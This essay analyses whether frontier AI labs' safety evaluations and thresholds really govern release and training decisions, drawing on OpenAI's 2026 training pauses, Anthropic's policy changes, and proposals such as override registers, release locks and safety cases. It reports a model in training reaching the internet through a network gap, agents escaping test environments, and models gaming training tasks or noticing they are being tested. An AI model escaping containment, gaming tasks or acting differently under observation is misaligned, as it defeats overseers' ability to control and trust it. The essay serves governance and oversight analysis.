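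Evaluations may have had more influence on when training resumed. OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it tested on a smaller scale, then restarted it on 28 August, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say what the smaller tests had found, or what result would have kept the run on hold. A requirement to install certain protections also differs from a requirement to pass a test, because a lab can schedule when it will finish installing them.

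The second pause came less than a month after that restart. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security improvements OpenAI made after the first pause had not been enough.

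An incident again caused the pause, but this time OpenAI had a written safety case for the run to compare it with. The safety case, which IANS quoted, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and relied on monitoring to catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption had proved false. OpenAI went back to its safety case, which nobody did for the Nimrod aircraft after a hot-air duct burst on one in 2004. OpenAI stopped the run in which the failure had occurred, as well as other work on its most capable models.

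Any lab would probably have stopped the run where the escape happened. The wider pause is better evidence that the safety case mattered, because a written list of assumptions makes it easier to see what else depends on the one that failed. But OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. California's Attorney General had been investigating it since August, and The Next Web reported that its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times that summer. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, in environments cut off from the internet.

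When the reason to stop is an incident rather than an evaluation, executives cannot easily argue that it is unrealistic, but some of the harm has already happened. A safety framework is meant to let a lab act on a test before anything goes wrong. Among OpenAI's decisions in 2026, the restrictions on Astra are the clearest example of this.

### Rules rewritten near a threshold

A lab can also respond to an approaching threshold by changing what the threshold requires. For example, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Anthropic called the change minor, and the standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

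Anthropic may well be right that theft was not the main danger, but it could have argued this at any time since 2023, and it did so in the week before it needed to meet the standard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it could have met the old standard by 22 May. If it could not, then without the amendment it would have had to delay Opus 4 or openly break its policy. The evaluation of Opus 4 then triggered weaker safeguards than the policy had promised two weeks earlier. JPMorgan likewise had a respectable argument for its new risk model, which it introduced while the bank was over its limit.

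On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. It wanted to replace text that it considered out of date and to cover training and internal research more fully. The Hugging Face attack had exposed its weakest protections in those two areas.

The timing looks as suspicious as Anthropic's, but the rules OpenAI introduced straight away were stricter than the old ones, and it went on to judge Astra under the old framework, including its Critical threshold. A lab trying to escape a result would have loosened its rules and judged Astra under the new ones. The harder test will come when OpenAI publishes the new framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that the company's requirements vary with the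 level of risk it sees. If the new framework leaves that judgement open, OpenAI will have more room to decide case by case, and the next model like Astra may not face the same rules.

Revisions can also make a rule more accurate. A lab that never updated its thresholds would eventually test for dangers that no longer mattered and miss new ones. The two cases differ in whether the lab applied the revised rule to a model it was already preparing to release, and in whether the revision made the requirements for that model stricter or looser.

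### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. An observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger this threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than twofold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the unredacted August report implied a factor of 1.97, close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

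Anthropic disclosed the change in filings for its public share sale. In the first, on 26 October, it stated that no current model exceeded the threshold and warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

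A threshold that a lab can cross by forecast lets the lab change a decision while there is still time. Benchmark results describe models that the lab has already built, so a lab that waits for them responds to finished research. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had some of the forecasts removed from METR's published assessment to avoid helping competitors.

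The threshold did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's safety document, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. This can be consistent with the earlier statement, which concerned the pace of the company's research as a whole. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy requires more monitoring, testing and reporting when the threshold is met, but requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful.

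Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei explains that the company had recently decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pre-training from November to January, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its behaviour. Amodei adds that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

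If that is right, the delay differs from both of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong. The passage describes a standard that the company raised and then found it did not meet. It mentions neither the threshold nor a test result, though the dates would fit a response to the threshold, since Anthropic crossed it and postponed the run in the same month. The separate pause in general releases is more clearly linked to testing, because Amodei said that the classifiers meant to stop misuse had fallen short.

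Anthropic had other reasons to want a public show of caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and that its shares rose on the news. The rise suggests that a delay may not always hurt a company, though Anthropic could not have counted on it. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to dismiss as publicity.

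Anthropic's policy requires another full risk report within six months of the last one, which means by February 2027. Anthropic could explain in that report whether the threshold led to the delay, but it may have started the training run by then.

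## Does making an evaluation binding make it less truthful?

When Anthropic met its threshold for AI-accelerated research in November 2026, its policy did not automatically require a pause. The policy it had replaced in February probably would have required one after a similar finding. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February, so it may be a coincidence that it met the threshold after changing the policy. But a lab has a stronger motive not to reach a finding that would have worse consequences for it, and making an evaluation binding makes those consequences worse.

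Making an evaluation binding can make it much less truthful at banks. German banks reported lower default risks where the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. There is much less evidence about AI labs, and most of it comes from Anthropic's account of its own old policy. That account and the incentives involved suggest that a binding evaluation is most likely to mislead when the test results are ambiguous, the required response is very expensive and most of the harm would fall on other people.

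### What happened under Anthropic's old policy

Anthropic came to think it might be unable, on its own, to build the safeguards its old policy would require for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says it is not currently possible to stop the most capable hackers' top-priority operations. As GovAI points out, the prospect of a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds.

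Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, felt enormous pressure from this to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky was defending a change he had argued for, so he had reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. Still, he was describing a weakness in his own employer's risk assessments, which companies rarely volunteer.

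A motive to reach a convenient answer matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because a tester can then lean towards either answer without writing anything false. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

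The same thing happened with AI research, where Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold had become more subjective than it liked. It had already partly avoided the problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it found that the model had crossed the threshold. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher of the two thresholds for AI research and dropped the promise of a written safety argument at the lower one. Nobody can now learn whether Anthropic would have declared the lower threshold crossed once the evidence was clear.

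The old policy did some good where the required response was feasible. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers against weapons misuse, and Karnofsky thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had these safeguards ready when it tested Claude Opus 4, so finding that the model needed them put a fairly small burden on the company.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against the idea that labs make only findings that cause them little disruption. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating when that conclusion still required it to pause some of its work. But it held Astra back by less than four weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought Anthropic's higher safety levels might have required a pause of years.

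### Who pays for a wrong answer

A bank that understates default risk when it prices its loans bears the loss itself, as in the earlier loan example. No study has measured the equivalent incentives at AI labs, so this comparison is based on reasoning, and the lab's figures are invented.

Suppose that fixing the safeguards on the fictional model Harrier would delay its release and cost the developer $100 million. Releasing it without the fix adds a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society is better off with the delay. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, its own expected cost is $10 million. It therefore expects to save $90 million by finding that Harrier is safe. The developer would be better off with an accurate finding only if it bore more than half of the damage.

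If the evaluation concerned biological weapons, the developer's share would probably be smaller still, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A lab would also learn from its errors more slowly than a bank with thousands of loans, which sees defaults every year. A lab that reports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 1% will most likely see no catastrophe, and may take this as confirmation of its estimate.

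The lab does bear much of the harm when other evaluations are inaccurate. If it overrates an agent's reliability and the agent then deletes customers' files, those customers will leave.

| What the evaluation measures | Who mainly pays if the result is too reassuring | Commercial pressure for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent does its work reliably | Customers, and then the lab as they leave | Strong |
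| Whether outsiders could steal the model's files | The lab, and anyone the thief attacks | Fairly strong |
| Whether a model might break out of a test environment | The lab and the organisations it breaks into | Some |
| Whether a model flatters its users | Users, though they may like it at first | Weak, and sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The public | Almost none |

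Commercial pressure for reliability also reduces only part of the danger from misaligned models. Customers constantly check whether an agent does what they ask, and they complain when it doesn't. But they would not notice a model that behaves well in ordinary work and sabotages something only in a rare situation, so their complaints cannot correct an evaluation of that risk.

Hacking ability is unusual because a lab may want to sell it. Harrier's developer would have reason to tell security firms that the model is excellent at finding flaws. If the developer called the same ability modest in its safety report, an outsider could compare the two claims, much as economists compared German banks' interest rates with their reported default risks. No lawful customer buys help with biological weapons, so the nearest comparison would be what the lab tells drug companies about its models' skill in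 biology.

Investors create a similar pressure. A company selling shares can be sued for hiding an important risk, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to disclose in its filings that AI research was getting faster. But investors may also like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, so a lab could be tempted to exaggerate. Commercial pressure makes an evaluation more accurate only if the lab loses money both when it overstates the result and when it understates it.

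### The dispute over the promise to pause

A lab can reduce the pressure on its evaluations by making less depend on them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. It defended the decision mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one that stops alone gives up its influence without making the world much safer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an interview in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead.

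Karnofsky added that a lab may become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. If it paused then, it might look alarmist, and some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 weakens the strongest version of this defence. It delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and its shares rose. But a lab that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand the much longer pause that the old policy could have required.

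GovAI accepted the change with reservations. In its view Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise, and fall behind if it had to pause;
- keep the promise, but use an escape clause when the time came;
- drop the promise and explain why.

GovAI preferred the last option because it was more honest than keeping a promise the company would not follow, and it had already thought a real pause unlikely. But it expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since admitting such a risk in a report would cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise to pause. It also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing more in return. GovAI thought Anthropic could have offered more, such as a promise to require board approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

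Many critics agreed that the old promise was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had used it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but conceded that the policy's first version and many employees, including Thomas, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and called this poor judgement.

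Outsiders who expect a lab to change a rule once it becomes hard to follow also have less reason to trust a finding that the rule doesn't apply yet.

The effect of dropping the promise to pause depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If it wouldn't have, it gave up little and removed a reason to slant its evaluation results. If there was a fair chance that it would have, the change removed a real constraint. There is no way to tell from the record, because Anthropic changed the policy before any finding required a pause.

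More candid reports could also have less effect on what the company does. In a second essay, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy contains no check a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

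### When every lab adds only a little risk

The old policy's escape clause relied on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that posed by competitors' models. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened this exception. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI thought a lab in this position would be tempted to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

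A lab may not even need to distort its results to report a low risk. Suppose five labs sell models that help equally with a certain kind of attack, and the chance of such an attack is 5% a year as long as any of the models is available. If one lab withdrew its model, attackers would use another. Each lab could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five models together create the whole 5%.

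The argument is much weaker for accidents during training than for dangerous abilities that competitors already sell, because competitors' training runs do not reduce the risk from a lab's own. If each of the five labs has an independent 1% chance of disastrously losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. The fifth lab adds almost a full percentage point to the 3.9% from the other four.

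Small increases also accumulate. If each new model poses 10% more risk than the most dangerous one before it, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each lab can call its own increase modest.

A lab estimating marginal risk also has to judge its competitors' models and safeguards, which it knows little about, and it benefits from assuming they are dangerous. A bank cannot reduce its capital requirement by arguing that other banks are reckless. Anthropic's current policy limits this temptation somewhat by requiring extra approval from the board and trust. Its risk reports also assess overall risk, so readers can at least see when the total is large even though the marginal risk is small.

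### A limit that applies to everyone

If a lab fears a bad evaluation result mainly because its competitors would overtake it, a limit that also bound those competitors would give it less reason to fear one. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among American AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

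In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific proposal that labs adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

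OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the measure depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

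Unlike most dangerous-capability tests, perplexity is a measure labs already rely on in their research, because it helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A lab that corrupted the measure it uses internally would mislead its own researchers, which is close to the reasoning behind the use test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. It quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because labs are also getting more out of the same computers.

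Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning instead. A lab could then build a much more capable agent while staying within the limit, without reporting a false number.

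The milestones that would let labs pass a limit raise the same difficulty as Anthropic's old thresholds. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a matter of judgement, and a lab waiting to pass the limit would have a strong motive to judge that people can. OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty. Unless labs trust one another's reports, each will still fear that an honest result would put it behind the others.

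### Making a costly result easier to report

Labs can reduce the bias without making evaluations optional, for example by separating the people who measure the danger from those who decide how to respond. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do both. Harrier's developer could instead have its testers sign their finding before executives see it, and let executives override the finding but not edit it. An executive who wanted to release Harrier despite the finding would then have to override it on the record.

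Separation inside a company has limits, because testers who own its shares still gain from a successful launch. Outside testers need not have that stake, but the lab still controls what they can see and publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check how well it supports the conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Using several would make it harder for a lab to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one unnoticed.

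Another remedy is a safety margin, which requires a lab to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024 because its methods could not confidently predict a model's abilities that far ahead. A margin also does little to encourage honest results if the lab faces the same heavy consequences at the lower threshold. If Harrier's release is delayed by six months once it breaks into five networks rather than ten, the developer has the same reason to count four break-ins instead of five as it would have had to count nine instead of ten.

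Smaller steps would weaken that motive. If each extra network added two weeks of testing and one more safeguard, leaving out a single break-in would save two weeks instead of six months. The website gentic.news argues for intermediate warning levels in biology on the similar grounds that a single final threshold biases labs towards finding that a model has not crossed it. It reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the protections for both of its weapons thresholds, although it had concluded that the model crossed only the lower one. A lab that will apply the safeguards either way has much less reason to bias the finding.

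A lab can also treat a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Vague tests then lead to more safeguards, so the lab has a reason to improve them, whereas it would benefit from vague tests if safeguards were required only after someone proved the danger. But the lab must define what counts as ruling out a danger. Otherwise it could give Harrier poor tools and little time, get a low score and claim to have ruled out the danger.

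The main drawback of this rule is that it can apply for a long time to models that are safe. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. That is tolerable when the safeguards are classifiers, because the company can keep selling the model. A pause of the same length would be far harder to sustain, and the pressure to find some way of ruling out the danger would return. If models become so capable that no available test could show they are safe, the rule becomes a fixed requirement, like the output floor for banks, and the safeguards apply regardless of the evaluation results.

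## What evidence would show that an evaluation governed a decision?

The strongest evidence would be a case in which a lab wrote down, before testing, which result would stop a release, then got that result and stopped the release. A lab whose models keep passing their tests cannot offer such a case. It can still record how it plans to respond to a bad result, much as a bank under the use test has to show its supervisor which decisions rely on its risk estimates.

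A lab could fake any one of these records, but faking several at once would be harder because a false entry in one tends to contradict another record.

### Records from before the decision

A lab can begin by writing down what it will do about each possible result of a test. For example, the developer of the fictional model Harrier decided that after five break-ins it would give outsiders no access to the model until the model's safeguards passed their own test. A fuller plan would add steps, such as letting only the security team use Harrier internally after ten break-ins. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to plan this way, with specific protections at each threshold and a readiness to pause. Such a plan shows that the lab chose its interpretation before seeing the score, although the lab might still not follow the plan.

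The easiest way to fake such a plan is to run the test quietly first. If Harrier had already broken into four networks in an informal trial, its developer could safely set the limit at five. A complete log of test runs, including those on half-trained versions, would expose this. The lab could also write several plans and later produce the one that suits it. To rule that out, it can publish a hash of the plan, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing one word changes the code, so anyone who later receives the plan can check that it is the original. If the lab adds random characters to the text first, the code reveals nothing about the plan's contents.

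Time stamps can show that the evaluation came before the official approval. But that approval may come long after the real decision, as the *Washington Post*'s story about the GPT-4o launch party suggests. An outsider should compare the date of the evaluation report with the date of the lab's first expensive commitment to the launch, such as a contract with a customer. A lab can also finish a report on time and leave it unread, so an outsider would also need a log of who opened it and when.

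When executives approve a release, they can sign a decision record naming the result that would have stopped it. If Harrier had broken into only three networks, the record might state that the executives were releasing it because of that score and would have waited for better safeguards at five. Such a record comes closest to the definition of governing, because it commits the people who can launch the model to a different decision after a different result. Outsiders can also hold the executives to it later. If the next model breaks into six networks and the lab releases it on schedule with the same safeguards, the earlier record probably did not reflect a real commitment.

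A lab could make the record meaningless by naming a stopping result that no current model could produce, such as breaking into all 20 networks within an hour. Readers can check for this by comparing recent models' results with the stopping result.

### Records of what the lab did

A lab could keep a register of overrides, as banks do, recording every time it went ahead despite a breached threshold, a failed test or a formal objection. Each entry would list who approved the exception, the reason and the date the approval expires. The lab would later add what happened, which would show whether the executives or the tests had been right more often.

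An override is some evidence that evaluations matter at a lab, since someone senior had to set the result aside openly. If a lab's register of overrides is long, setting results aside is probably too easy. An empty register is harder to interpret, because the lab may have had no bad results or may have avoided recording them. Credit Suisse adopted a milder simulation and raised its limits for Archegos, and a register of overrides alone could have missed both changes. A lab should therefore also record every test or threshold that staff changed, and every result they disregarded, while testing a model.

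A list of releases that the lab delayed, narrowed or dropped is stronger evidence, because it shows what the lab gave up. For each release, the list would give the original plan, the test result, the change and what the lab lost as a result. A lab could pad the list by blaming its evaluations for a delay caused by a shortage of computing power, or by announcing an early launch date that it never meant to keep. Its internal schedule from before the test would help to reveal either tactic. Dropped models are the hardest to check, since outsiders may never have heard of them and the lab could present a commercial failure as a safety decision.

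The lab should also be able to account for every test result over a threshold. If the test logs show seven such results in a year, the lab might point to four releases that it changed and three overrides. If it can account for only five, someone ignored or reinterpreted the other two.

### Schedules, locks and rehearsals

A lab that might cancel a launch has to plan for that possibility. Harrier's developer could schedule the launch for March if the safeguards pass and May if they fail, and sign contracts that allow the later date without a penalty. It could also hold back the computing budget for Harrier's successor until the testers report. These arrangements are better evidence than a promise because they cost money whether or not Harrier passes. They would be weak evidence if the engineers had privately expected to need until May anyway.

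The launch schedule can also be evidence of pressure that doesn't appear in a written policy. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

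A lab could also build a lock into its release system that blocks staff from copying Harrier to the public servers, or opening it to more staff, until the testers have signed electronically. The lock keeps people from skipping the evaluation in a hurry, and the system logs every attempt. But an administrator may be able to bypass it, and the testers' signature may mean only that they finished a report, not that Harrier passed. An outsider would learn more from how often the testers had refused to sign.

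OpenAI has built controls of this kind for training. In August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that when the company's monitoring flags a model's suspected crossing of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. These controls make stopping quicker and easier, but they respond to what a model does during training, whereas a release lock would depend on an evaluation.

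Executives can also rehearse a failure. The testers would give them a realistic report that Harrier had failed, and observers would record how long they took to stop the launch and whether they began to question the test. This lets a lab see how it responds to a bad result before a dangerous model produces one. However, executives who know it is an exercise lose nothing by cancelling. A surprise exercise would be more convincing, but it could teach them to dismiss a real warning as another drill. Even an announced rehearsal can uncover practical problems, such as nobody knowing who has the authority to cancel a launch at the weekend.

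### Ten releases and no changes

Suppose that a lab makes ten releases and changes none of them after testing. An outsider begins with even odds that the lab's evaluations govern its releases, and supposes that each release had a 20% chance of a result that deserved a change, such as a delay or a stronger safeguard. If the evaluations govern, the chance that all ten releases go ahead unchanged is:

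0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

If the evaluations do not govern, the lab would have changed nothing whatever the results, so the chance is 1. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations by how well each predicted what happened. With even odds at the start, the probability that the evaluations govern is now:

0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 1) ≈ 0.097

It has fallen from 50% to about 10%, although nobody has seen the lab ignore a bad result.

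The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of releases deserved a change. If only 5% did, ten unchanged releases would be fairly likely at either kind of lab, and the probability would fall only to about 37%. A lab that builds strong safeguards early, as Anthropic did before it tested Claude Opus 4, will have fewer releases that need a late change. The calculation also treats the ten releases as independent. If the lab used the same easy test for all of them, an outsider learns much less from them than from ten separate tests.

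Now suppose the lab delayed one of the ten releases and gave its evaluation as the reason. A lab whose evaluations govern its decisions would make exactly one change in ten releases about 27% of the time. A lab that ignores its evaluations might also delay a release for some other reason and claim it was being cautious. If it does this with 2% of its releases, it will have exactly one such delay in ten releases about 17% of the time. The probability that the evaluations govern is then about 60%. If it does this with 5% of its releases, the probability drops below 50%, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the outsider can verify the lab's reason.

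Written stop conditions change the inference more, because the outsider no longer has to guess which releases should have been changed. Suppose the lab wrote down before each test what result would stop the release, and none of the ten models reached it. Both kinds of lab would have released all ten, so the probability stays at 50%. The unchanged releases no longer count against the lab, but they don't show that it would have obeyed its own conditions. An outsider might also begin to doubt the tests, because if each model really had a 20% chance of reaching its stopping result, all ten would pass only about one time in nine.

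If one of the ten models reached its stopping result and the lab delayed only that release, the probability that evaluations govern the lab's releases would rise to about 98%. A lab that ignored its evaluations would have had a 2% chance of delaying that release for an unrelated reason. The 98% figure assumes that the lab did not stage the delay to look as if it followed its evaluations, so a two-month delay is more convincing than a two-day one. If the lab released the model unchanged, the probability would fall almost to zero, unless the lab had recorded a good reason in its register of overrides.

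### Keeping a safety case current

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale fire. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and several other industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate a facility. The decision to proceed therefore depends on the safety case, at least formally.

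A lab can create a similar dependence inside the company. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a separate internal team approve the case before leadership uses it to make a decision. The first page of Harrier's case could name the decision, who will make it and what result would change it. Each assumption would have an employee responsible for checking it. For example, if the case assumes that a classifier blocks most hacking requests, that employee would test the classifier every month, and the lab would stop accepting new customers if the classifier failed.

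The case also needs an expiry date, because a model can become more dangerous after release as users find better prompts and build better tools around it. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows in advance for a year of such improvements and a certain amount of further training, and must prepare a new case once either limit is reached. If Harrier's developer released it in March 2027 on these terms, it would need a new case by March 2028 to keep the model available. Without an expiry date, the developer might never revisit the old case, because continuing to sell Harrier would require no decision.

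Engineers from older industries think that AI safety cases start too late. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most of these cases are made at deployment and rest on tests that found nothing wrong with the model. Aircraft makers rely on decisions they made throughout the design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of their argument. Kelly argued about earlier safety cases that engineers who start one early can still change the design. For an AI model, the design includes the training data.

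Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to write separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. Separate cases have the practical advantage that each can be tied to one decision. A lab could keep that advantage and still account for effects across stages by maintaining a single case and requiring a new approval before each stage.

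The existence of a safety case is weak evidence that an evaluation governed a decision. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) support the method in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, but they acknowledge that it can degenerate into paperwork and accept Leveson's point that there is little evidence for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development. An outsider could test that reply by comparing successive versions of the case. If no version led the lab to change the model, its safeguards or its plans, the document was probably a formality.

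### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that set out what the safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, summarises them in detail and reports that OpenAI was still putting them into practice.

The documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Staff check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use, which would let an investigator compare the safety case with what happened.

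The approval process has several steps:

1. The training team completes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

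The dissent report resembles the "risk cases" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod accident. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. OpenAI's version keeps the argument for safety but has someone else look for dangers, which may work better than asking one team to do both.

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to start one, the reverse of the arrangement at Credit Suisse. But some of the leaders with a veto are also responsible for research progress and would lose from using it. If OpenAI published how many runs its leaders had vetoed, sent back or approved despite a dissent report, outsiders could judge whether the review had any effect.

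Other parts of the guidelines keep the safety case current. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This goes further than the August rule, under which staff were expected to pause the run themselves. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. It had in effect done this on 20 September, when a model reached the internet. The guidelines also make the leader in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and the response to any incident, and make safety part of performance reviews.

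卜's summary mentions no evaluation result that would block a run by itself, so the leaders can approve a run after almost any score if none of them objects. OpenAI could fix this by having the training team state in the safety case which results would stop the run, and by treating a decision to continue after such a result as an override.

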